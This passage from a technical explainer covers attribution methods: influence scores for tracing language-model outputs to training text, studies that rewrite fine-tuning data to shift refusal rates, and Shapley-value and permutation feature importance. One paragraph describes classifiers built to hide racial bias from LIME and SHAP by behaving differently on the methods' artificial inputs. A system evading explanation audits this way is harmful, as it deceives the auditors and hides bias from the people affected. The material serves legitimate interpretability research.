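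Sindlinger and colleagues then kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each query, they ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version than the incorrect version. They tested plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC on a sample of 5 million sentences. For facts, they added the relevant sentences to the sample. The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that had the target property, for the best of the three methods on the largest models.

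| Property | Correct and incorrect version | Best influence method | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Worse |
| Wh-islands (limits on moving question words) | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About equal |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% | Worse |
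| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 26% | Worse |

BM25 probably found reflexives perfectly because the two versions differ in a single word, so the comparison reduces to a search for "himself". It does worse on facts because there it searches for "France" and finds many sentences that don't mention Paris. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct version alone, BM25 did much better on facts. This setting is also more realistic, because someone investigating a model's output rarely has a matching incorrect version. Without the comparison, influence scores did nearly as well on existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but they needed it for reflexives and negative polarity items.

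K-FAC was the best method for grammar and TrackStar for facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Many of the sentences counted as misses were still related to the query. For example, if the query is "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could teach the model something about noun-pronoun agreement.

For Wikipedia facts, 66% of the texts in K-FAC's top ten named only one of the two entities in the fact, and 19% named both. 22% of the texts were fragments without a finite verb, such as a city name followed by a date. These fragments are an artefact of the method, which scales all gradients to the same length and so gives a single name in a very short text a large weight.

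### Distributed learning or poor estimates

Flaws in the scores may not fully explain these low figures for facts. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points on Common Corpus, from 18.8%, and by 3.2 points on Wikipedia, from 20.5%. A model that can complete a fact without the sentences that state it must have learned the answer from other text, and an accurate attribution method should return that text. For instance, a model might learn to associate a type of surname with a country. The filter may also have missed sentences that refer to an entity by an unusual name.

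The small net drop combines larger losses and gains. On Common Corpus, the full model got about 113 of the 601 facts with enough support in the corpus right. The filtered model got 52 of these wrong and 61 right, but it also got about 30 others right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, removing the sentences about Warsaw can make Prague the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. However, they trained with a single seed, and the two models saw their data in different orders, so some of the gains and losses may be chance. Facts lost by chance still count in the precision figures, although no sentence is responsible for their loss.

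For entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that named at least one of the two entities. In the retrieval test, however, they counted a sentence as a hit only if it named both. Some of the 66% may therefore be text that the model did need.

Yu and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity in a fine-tuning test that used invented facts, which appeared only in the documents that taught them. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of these documents, but with 50 differently worded documents per fact it found less than 10%. EK-FAC's recall fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that copied the query's format but contained irrelevant facts reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout.

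Some of the decline with repetition is expected, because if 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting any one of them hardly changes the model, so each should get a low score. But this redundancy cannot explain the whole failure. Yu and colleagues recovered most of the missing documents from the same models by changing the loss and the token scores, so the gradients contained information that the usual scores obscured.

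Yu and colleagues also tested their changes on an existing fact-tracing benchmark by removing the top-ranked documents, retraining with eight seeds, and measuring how far accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 46% with their version of EK-FAC, compared with 30% for the standard version, and by 40% with their version of TRAK, compared with 8%. The standard scores had therefore missed text the model depended on. Poor estimates account for part of the low retrieval scores in these fine-tuning tests, and probably in pretraining too, but nobody has measured how large a part.

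### Acting on the scores

Attribution methods that measure the same thing should rank the same documents highly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Methods that used different kinds of information produced rankings with little in common. Even among the gradient-based methods, the rankings from influence functions and plain gradient similarity were almost uncorrelated.

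Schoenegger and Roth argue that methods with low rank correlation may still agree on which of two documents matters more. They used one method's scores to predict which document in a pair another method would rank higher, and this worked well for influence functions and gradient similarity. But they fitted a separate weight for each query, and a negative weight would let them predict a reversed ranking just as well. Two methods could therefore pass this test while ranking documents in opposite orders for some queries. An analyst who replaces one method with another that needs less compute should compare their rankings directly.

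Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether changing the top-ranked examples changes a model's behaviour. They used EK-FAC to find fine-tuning examples that affected how often four open-weight models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They selected 2.5% of the data, either deleted those examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, and retrained with the data in the same order. Deletion and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved behaviour in the opposite direction from the prediction. Rewriting the responses could make the models decline either more or less often, and it worked better on the selected examples than on random ones.

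They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows results on two safety tests for examples that influence scores marked as strengthening refusal and for random examples. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

| Change to the examples | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
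| None | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Deletion and doubling test the influence formula directly, because both only change an example's weight. Deleting the selected examples should have weakened refusal more than deleting random ones, but weakened it less. Doubling their weight should have strengthened refusal, but slightly weakened it. The rewriting results show that the scores can be used to find examples worth changing, but much of the effect comes from the new responses. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to discourage refusal did almost as much damage as rewriting the selected ones. Rewriting the selected examples to encourage refusal also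 made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

These results seem to conflict with the successful removal tests by Ruis and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, perhaps partly because the studies tested different behaviours. A model's knowledge of a fact can depend on a few documents, but thousands of the examples left after the removal may still teach it when to refuse, and it may have learned some of this in pretraining.

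Choosing pretraining data is harder still, because it requires predicting the effect of text that the model hasn't learned from yet. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that a document that taught a model something may add little when repeated, and that one that had no effect early on may become useful once the model has learned the prerequisites. They recommend using attribution to find general properties of useful text, which developers can then test on new data.

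Their main example is IF-Guide, a method for making models less toxic. For a model with 160 million parameters, removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced toxic output by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. IF-Guide instead penalised about 2% of the tokens during training, after correcting for common words and isolated outliers. This made toxic output 4 to 10 times less frequent or severe in models with up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. Matlin and colleagues note that a toxicity classifier that needs little compute might do as well, once the compute used to calculate influence is included. They propose a comparison at equal total compute but have not run one.

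### Who can compute the scores

Computing influence scores requires a model's training text and its weights, which are needed to calculate gradients. Users of a closed model usually have neither, and they cannot work out a training document's gradient from the model's outputs. BM25 does not need the weights, but it still needs the training text.

Researchers could run the large pretraining studies because the companies that built the models gave them access. Grosse and colleagues worked with Anthropic, Chang and colleagues with Google DeepMind, and Ruis and colleagues with Cohere. An outsider cannot repeat such a study on a closed model or check a developer's account of which data caused an output. Published weights are not enough if the developer keeps the pretraining data private. Luo and colleagues could study several open-weight models because they attributed behaviour only to fine-tuning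 data, which they had.

An outsider could train a smaller model on similar public text and compute scores for that model instead. Those scores might show which kinds of text tend to produce a behaviour, but they could not identify the documents behind a particular output of the closed model. Lee and colleagues found that scores for individual blocks of text can be almost unrelated even between two runs that differ only in their random seed.

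## Deleting one feature from a network that expects all of them

To find out how much one column of data contributes to a regression, an analyst can delete the column and fit the regression again. A trained network can't skip an input, so the analyst has to fill the gap. The usual choices are:

- a fixed value, such as zero, the feature's mean or a grey patch over part of an image
- a random value from the data, chosen without regard to the other features
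- a random value that fits the remaining features, such as a plausible patch of fur in a photograph of a dog
- no value at all, which means training a new network without the feature

The simplest way to delete a feature is to replace it with a fixed value, but that value can have a meaning of its own. If zero stands for black, replacing a black pixel with zero changes nothing, so the pixel gets a score of zero even if its blackness helped the network identify the object. Replacing a feature with its mean can give it a value that no example has, such as 0.5 for a yes-or-no answer coded as 1 or 0.

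When random values replace the deleted feature, the analyst runs the network many times and averages the outputs. This can give a different result from a single run with the feature's mean. For example, if the output is x² and the feature x is equally often −1 and 1, the output at the mean is 0 but the average output is 1.

### The Shapley value of a feature

Let v(S) be the network's output, or its average output, when only the features in the set S keep their actual values. With k features, the Shapley value of feature i is

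φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, this weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it contains one feature and 1/3 when it contains two. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so long inputs require approximations.

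Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list the three axioms that make this division of the total unique:

- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets a score of zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two functions.

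All three axioms concern v and don't restrict how the analyst derives it from the network f, so they determine the scores only once the analyst has chosen a replacement rule.

### Two identical features

Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both features have a mean of 0 and equal 1 for the input in question. The output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the two features' scores have to add up to 1.

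| Features that keep their values | v with independent replacement | v with conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two rules differ only when x₂ alone keeps its value. Independent replacement then draws x₁ from the whole dataset, where it averages 0. Conditional replacement draws x₁ only from examples where x₂ is 1, and x₁ is also 1 in all of them.

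With independent replacement, x₁ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never adds anything, so their scores are 1 and 0. With conditional replacement, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. x₂ gets credit even though the model ignores it. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because x₂ does add something to v.

Suppose training had instead produced the model 5x₁ − 4x₂, which gives the same output as the first model on every example in the data. Conditional replacement still gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5, but independent replacement gives 5 and −4.

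The same effect occurs, but is milder, when features are strongly correlated without being identical. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where the features have means of 0 and equal variances, and explains its output for an input where every feature is 1. Independent replacement gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations. If the features are normally distributed and only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, at 0.9, conditional replacement gives 1, 2.45 and 2.55.

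### Describing the model or describing the data

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for independent replacement because a program's inputs cause its output, whatever relationships the features have in the outside world. To measure the effect of some inputs, the analyst should set them by hand and let the others vary as they usually do. Setting x₂ by hand doesn't change x₁, even if the two always match in the data, so the analyst doesn't need to know what causes what in the world.

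The original SHAP paper defined v with conditional replacement, but its general-purpose algorithm approximated this with independent replacement because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider independent replacement the correct definition, so they think it is a mistake to try to approximate the conditional version more closely.

The argument for conditional replacement is that a model can depend on information it never receives directly. A lender's model might exclude race but use a neighbourhood that predicts it. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Independent replacement gave body mass index a score of zero, while conditional replacement gave it a nonzero score and reduced the scores of the other features. Conditional replacement could also reveal that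 a model relies on a sensitive feature its developer had excluded, though Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could find such proxies too.

However, conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. On an input where both are 1, each gets a score of ½. If the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B, then A gets ⅔ and B and C get ⅙ each, as in the earlier market with one left glove and two right ones. B and C together now get less than B did alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore give different results. With independent replacement, adding a feature that the model ignores doesn't change the other features' scores.

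Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, and they tested one case of each kind. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they set up to ten features to their means, starting with the highest-ranked one, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the ranking from independent replacement, but the test favours that method by design. The model was a logistic regression, and they measured risk in log-odds, where such a model is linear. A feature's score under independent replacement is then exactly the change from setting it to its mean. Janzing and colleagues' numerical tests have the same weakness, because they also use linear models and treat this change as the correct score.

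The second case used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a lasso, and ranked the genes by their scores. A lasso is a regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional replacement found more of the 40 genes than independent replacement did. But independent replacement did about as well when applied to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights across correlated features.

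*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third rule, in which the analyst asks what would happen if someone intervened in the real world to set the known features to their values. The resulting scores match those from independent replacement if a common cause produces the correlation between two features, and those from conditional replacement if the two features influence each other. The analyst therefore has to know which situation applies.

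Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, trace such disagreements to different meanings of "unimportant". They advise against comparing two methods on a benchmark unless both use the same meaning. The table applies their definitions to the model that outputs x₁, assuming that the true outcome also always equals x₁.

| A feature is unimportant if | x₁ | x₂, the copy |
|---|---|---|
| changing it alone never changes the model's output | Important | Unimportant |
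| it tells us nothing about the outcome on its own | Important | Important |
| it adds no information to the other features | Unimportant | Unimportant |
| the best possible model without it is just as accurate | Unimportant | Unimportant |
| changing it in the world does not affect the outcome | Depends on the causes | Depends on the causes |

### Inputs unlike the training data

Independent replacement measures how the model responds to any combination of inputs, including those that never occur. If x₁ and its copy x₂ are always −1 or 1, the data contain only the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Independent replacement also tests the pair (1, −1), for which the model x₁ outputs 1 and the model 5x₁ − 4x₂ outputs 9. Both models give the same outputs on the training data, so the starting parameters may decide which one training produces, as with the flat direction in the a + b model. The scores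 of 5 and −4 are accurate for the second model, but they mostly reflect what it does on inputs it will never receive.

Permutation importance has the same problem. It shuffles one feature's values across the dataset, runs the trained model on the result and measures how much the loss rises. The method is popular because it works with any model and requires no retraining. But Hooker and Mentch (2019) note in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that if the features include sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

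They simulated data in which the correct ranking was known. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the ninth had 1.2. They fitted linear models, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks with 20 hidden units to 2,000 examples. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the same order for all three models. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked them above the other three features of weight 1 in the forests and networks, and often above the ninth. It still gave the correct order for the linear models.

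To find out why, Hooker and Mentch fitted forests and neural networks to data with two correlated features, only the first of which affected the outcome. Among the training examples, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on the first feature. Further away, they also depended on the second, because each tree predicted the average outcome of whichever group of training examples its splits led to. The networks' predictions there varied more from one trained network to the next. For both kinds of model, shuffling moved many inputs into these poorly learned regions and made the irrelevant feature look important. More data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, even with 5,000 examples.

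Someone could also exploit this weakness. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that made biased decisions on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that these two explanation methods create. One classifier labelled criminal defendants as high or low risk, and agreed with a purely race-based rule on 91% of unseen cases. In 84% of cases, SHAP still failed to rank race as the most important feature. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a classifier, but an auditor can't rely on these explanations if the developer has a reason to hide something.

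### Realistic replacements and their costs

Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs but requires a model of how the features are related. Searching the data for examples that match the known features rarely works when there are many features, because there may be no other example with the same values. Researchers have instead fitted normal distributions to the data, given more weight to similar examples, or trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs.

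Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a restricted form of shuffling for permutation importance. They transform each feature to follow a normal distribution, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors and convert the results back. They prove that the new examples follow the same distribution as the original data if the transformed features are jointly normal. In an example with two features correlated at 0.95, the new points stayed within the cloud of real ones, whereas ordinary shuffling put many far outside it. Some tables of measurements may meet the normality condition, but the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence are very unlikely to.

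Shuffling only the errors also changes what the importance measures. If a linear model has two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, each feature leaves 19% of the other's variance unpredicted. By Hooker and Mentch's formulas, a feature's importance is then 19% of its value under ordinary shuffling. If the second feature is an exact copy of the first, both have an importance of zero, even though the model may depend entirely on the information they share. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend also removing correlated features in pairs.

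Conditional scores can take a lot of computation, even for linear models. In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues took six hours on a laptop to estimate them from 1,000 samples, although they had simplified the calculation by assuming normally distributed features. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds.

For images and text, an analyst can fill the gap with a generative model. This produces more natural inputs than a grey patch, but the generator may restore the evidence the analyst wanted to remove. If the analyst deletes a dog's head, a good generator will draw another head to match the body. The classifier will still label the image as a dog, so the head will seem to matter little, even if the classifier relied on it. The generator may also have learned relationships that the classifier never did, in which case the scores partly reflect the generator.

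Developers can train a network to handle missing features by hiding a random set of features in each training example, usually with a marker that distinguishes a hidden feature from a real zero. With squared error as the loss, the best output for a partly hidden input is the average outcome given the visible features. This masked training therefore approximates conditional replacement without generating any values. The number of hidden features has to range from a few to nearly all, because a network trained with only a few hidden may do badly when many are.

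Training the network on masked inputs from the start changes the network that people will use, and may make it less accurate on complete inputs. Researchers can instead leave the original network unchanged and train a second one to predict its outputs from masked inputs. The attribution scores then depend on how accurate the second network's predictions are, and these may be worst for rare combinations of features.

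The following table compares the computation each method needs for an attribution that uses 1,000 sets of features, with ten random draws per set where the method needs them. A run means passing one input through the network.

| Replacement | Scores for x₁ and its copy | Cost | What the analyst has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or the mean | 1 and 0 | 1,000 runs | The network's behaviour on artificial inputs |
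| Independent draws | 1 and 0 | 10,000 runs | The network's behaviour on artificial inputs |
| Generative infilling or another learned conditional model | 0.5 and 0.5 | 10,000 generated inputs and 10,000 runs, plus training the generator if none exists | The generator |
| A second network trained with masking | 0.5 and 0.5 | One extra training run, then 1,000 runs | The second network |
| Retraining without the missing features | 0.5 and 0.5 | Up to 1,000 training runs | That the new networks use the data as the original did |

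Retraining needs no artificial values, and for permutation importance it takes only one new model per feature. Hooker and Mentch tried dropping the feature, and also shuffling it before retraining to keep the number of inputs the same. In their simulations, both methods ranked the features in the same order as conditional replacement. They also used a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features to compare ordinary permutation importance with shuffling and retraining. Temperature seemed important under the ordinary method but quite unimportant after retraining, probably because other features carried much of the same information. The original forest may still have relied heavily on temperature, since a retrained model can learn to use a substitute that the original ignored.

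## The number of feature combinations in long inputs

Calculating a Shapley value directly requires the network's output for all 2ᵏ subsets of the k input features. Twenty features have about a million subsets. At 1,000 runs per second, evaluating them all takes 17 minutes, but 40 features would take 35 years. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 10³⁰¹ subsets.

### When exact calculation is feasible

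An algorithm that uses a model's structure may not have to try every set of features. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove that exact Shapley values take only polynomial time to compute for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add up the outputs of many trees, so the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds if the missing features get fixed values or independent random ones. For an ensemble, the additivity axiom lets the analyst calculate the scores for each tree separately and add them.

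Adding scores doesn't work for ensembles that classify by majority vote, and the problem is NP-hard for them. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give us one for thousands of other problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. With conditional replacement based on a finite dataset, the problem is NP-hard even for linear regression.

Marzouk and colleagues also prove that Shapley values are hard to compute for several kinds of neural network, even with fixed replacement values. To see why, suppose a network outputs 1 if its first k inputs satisfy some logical formula and one extra input is present, and 0 otherwise. Adding the extra input raises the output by 1 for every set that satisfies the formula and changes nothing for the others, so its Shapley value is above zero exactly when some set satisfies the formula. A fairly small network can encode any such formula, so computing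 the Shapley value is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can be satisfied, which is NP-hard.

The difficulty of computing SHAP scores also depends on which model output they explain. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) shows that computing them for the predicted probability of a logistic regression can be intractable, even if all features are independent. The log-odds of the same model are linear in the features, so their SHAP scores take almost no computation.

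Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that modern software solves many NP-hard problems in practice. But for deep networks with long inputs, researchers usually settle for estimates.

### Estimating the values from samples

Permutation sampling follows from the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders:

1. Put the features in a random order.
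2. Run the network with every feature replaced.
3. Restore the features one at a time in that order, run the network after each, and credit the change in output to the feature just restored.
4. Repeat with m random orders and average each feature's credits.

Each order takes about k runs. The credits within an order always add up to the difference between the output on the original input and the output with every feature replaced. Even a single order therefore satisfies completeness, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

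A score's typical error is the standard deviation of the feature's credit across orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Suppose a network outputs 1 if more than half of its 1,000 tokens are present and 0 otherwise. Every token's true score is 0.001, but in each order the 501st token added gets all the credit. After 100 orders, or about 100,000 runs, at least 900 tokens still have a score of zero, and the rest have scores at least ten times too high. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true score would take about 100 million runs.

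KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm from the original SHAP paper, uses a regression instead. It runs the network on a sample of sets and fits a linear model that predicts v(S), the output when only the features in S keep their values:

v(S) ≈ φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the features i in S

The fit must match the output exactly for the empty set and the full set. Every other set has the weight

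(k − 1) / [ C(k, |S|) · |S| · (k − |S|) ]

where C(k, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. If the regression includes every set, the coefficients φᵢ are exactly the Shapley values. The weights favour very small and very large sets. With 1,000 features, the sets that contain a single feature have 250 times as much total weight as those that contain 500.

The two exact matches leave k − 1 coefficients to estimate. With fewer than k − 1 runs, infinitely many solutions fit equally well. Software can pick one by penalising large coefficients, but the scores then depend heavily on the penalty. With somewhat more runs, the solution is unique but not necessarily accurate, because any effect that a linear model can't represent acts as noise. Marzouk and colleagues note that KernelSHAP's results have no formal guarantee.

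Researchers sometimes test few feature sets for the size of the input. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, estimated Shapley values for six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, treating each frame and each word as a feature. They used 5,000 feature sets per question because the error had begun to level off by that number in a test on one model. That model received 10 frames, whereas their largest input had 180 frames and, on one dataset, about 130 words. For an input of that size, 5,000 runs cover only about 16 complete orderings of the features. Their experiments still took 7,200 GPU hours in total.

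### What a single score per feature leaves out

Even exact Shapley values can mislead when features interact. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model rates the review's sentiment with "never" and "fails" each present or hidden, as in the second column below. Adding "never" lowers the rating by 1 if "fails" is hidden and raises it by 2 if "fails" is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The same goes for "fails".

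| Words present | Model's rating | Rating implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "never" | −1 | 0.5 |
| "fails" | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Both words seem mildly positive, although hiding either one makes the review negative. The ratings can be written as −1 for each word present, plus 3 if both are present. The Shapley value splits this interaction of 3 equally between the words, so each scores −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. The words would get the same scores in a model where each one added 0.5 independently of the other.

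If the rating with both words hidden were 1 instead of 0, each word would have a Shapley value of zero, even though hiding either one alone would still change the rating from 1 to −1.

Reporting interactions separately would solve this, but there are too many to check one by one. A thousand features have about 500,000 pairs, 166 million triples and 8 trillion groups of five. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, methods that score every interaction could handle pairs only in inputs of up to 63 features, and groups of four only in inputs of up to 15.

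### Looking for the few parts that matter

A long prompt often contains only a few passages that affect a given answer. *ContextCite* (2024), by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, relies on this to trace a language model's statement to sentences or other parts of its context. The method removes random groups of sentences and measures how probable the original statement remains. It then fits a linear model to the log-odds of that probability with a lasso, which sets most of the weights to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that the lasso can learn a useful model from fewer runs than there are sentences, because only a few weights have to be estimated well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each from a news summarisation and a question-answering dataset.

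The result is still one weight per sentence. Suppose the model gives an answer only if two particular sentences are both present. When sentences are removed at random, the best linear fit gives these two equal weights. It gives them the same weights if either sentence is enough on its own, even though deleting just one would then change nothing.

SPEX looks for interactions without listing them all. It writes the output as a sum with one term for every set T of features:

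v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|

where |S ∩ T| is the number of T's members that are present. A term changes sign whenever one of its members appears or disappears. For "never fails", the coefficient F is 0.75 for the pair and −0.25 for each single word. The pair's term has the same value when both words are present as when neither is, so it adds nothing to the total that the Shapley values divide. The largest coefficient therefore has no effect on either word's score.

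SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses which features to hide so that it can calculate 256 sums from the measured outputs, each combining many coefficients. It does this for three different groupings of the coefficients. Most sums then contain at most one large coefficient. Changing the hidden features in a planned way flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that depends on which features it involves. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, like those in digital communication, to convert the pattern into a list of features. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found from the sums and searches them again.

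Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with a small sentiment classifier, comparing it with KernelSHAP and an ordinary linear fit to random sets. They used R² to measure how well each method predicted the classifier's output on 10,000 new random sets per review. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Words in the review | Runs per review | R², SPEX | R², linear fit | R², KernelSHAP |
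|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 16,000–22,000 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 0.93 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 31,000–35,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 1,024–2,047 | About 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

For the longest reviews, SPEX used only about 82 coefficients on average. Its advantage over the linear fit was smaller on some harder tasks. When a 3-billion-parameter language model answered questions about passages of 512 to 1,023 words, R² was 0.55 for SPEX and 0.48 for the linear fit.

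The test puts KernelSHAP at a disadvantage because random sets leave out about half the words, whereas KernelSHAP gives most weight to sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. The ratings of a long review probably also vary little when a random half of its words is missing, so even a modest error in the average prediction can push R² far below zero. The test also provides little evidence about small edits to a readable sentence, which are often what a user has in mind.

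One of Kang and colleagues' case studies did include such an edit. They gave Llama 3.2 3B a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The last sentence says that pulling the lever might cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The model was right only 11.8% of the time. SHAP gave positive scores to many of the words around "pulling" and "lever", suggesting that they helped. According to SPEX, many words in the last sentence pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which is consistent with the SPEX result. This is only one puzzle, but it compares the explanations with an actual change in behaviour.

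### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten at equal fidelity. They noticed that important interactions tend to come with interactions among fewer of the same features. To measure this, they took 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, and removed one feature at a time from each of the strongest interactions. More than 80% of the resulting sets were also among the strongest interactions.

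ProxySPEX runs the network on random sets and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the network's output. These are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the coefficients F(T) from the trees, without running the network again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fidelity of the full set.

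Butler and colleagues tested budgets of 2 to 8 times k·log₂k runs, where k is the number of words in the input. A text of 512 words therefore took between 9,000 and 37,000 runs. ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso, and the gap grew with the budget because the lasso stopped improving.

The trees work less well when an interaction has no smaller interactions among the same features. In the variant of "never fails" where hiding both words gives a rating of 1, the single-word coefficients are zero. A tree that splits on one word at a time gains nothing from its first split, so it may never find the pair. ProxySPEX's trees did much worse in simulations with interactions of this kind.

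Even the smallest of these budgets is too large for very long prompts. For 100,000 tokens, it is 3.3 million runs, or 38 days at one run per second. If the analyst scores 25-token sentences instead of single tokens, there are 4,000 features, and the same rule gives about 96,000 runs, or 27 hours.

### Choosing the unit

The analyst decides what counts as a feature. In an image, it can be a pixel, a square patch or the outline of an object. In a text, it can be a token, a word, a sentence or a whole document. Larger units need fewer runs of the model and are often easier to interpret, but they hide the effects of their parts. Treating "never fails" as one unit gives it a score of 1, which describes the phrase well but does not show that each word reverses the effect of the other.

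Merging features can also change the total credit they receive. If the two owners of right gloves in the earlier market count as one player, their combined share rises from about 33 cents to 50. Similarly, a sentence's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores, even when the model, input and replacement rule are the same.

Pollard and Wray's results show how much the ranking can depend on grouping. For each question, they added up the absolute scores separately for the video frames, the words in the question and the words in the answer options, then calculated the average per frame or word. The table shows the totals and averages as shares for the model VideoLLaMA3 on 50 questions from the EgoSchema dataset, along with the drop in accuracy when they hid each part completely.

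| Part of the input | Share by total | Share by average per feature | Drop in accuracy when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.30 | 0.14 | 26 points |
| Question | 0.14 | 0.40 | 6 points |
| Answer options | 0.56 | 0.46 | 48 points |

The video gets about twice as much total credit as the question. But the question gets almost three times as much credit per word as the video gets per frame, because the video has 180 frames and a question has only about 24 words. Hiding whole parts of the input gives the same order as the totals. The averages describe a typical frame or word, and they depend on how finely the analyst divides the video. If the model received twice as many nearly identical frames, each would probably get about half the credit.

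The totals add up absolute values, so positive and negative sampling errors don't cancel as they largely would in a plain sum, and errors in 180 small scores can make the video look more important than it is. Pollard and Wray also asked Gemini to rank the frames by relevance and found almost no correlation with the Shapley ranking. They conclude that the models often focus on irrelevant frames, but noisy scores could also produce such a weak correlation.

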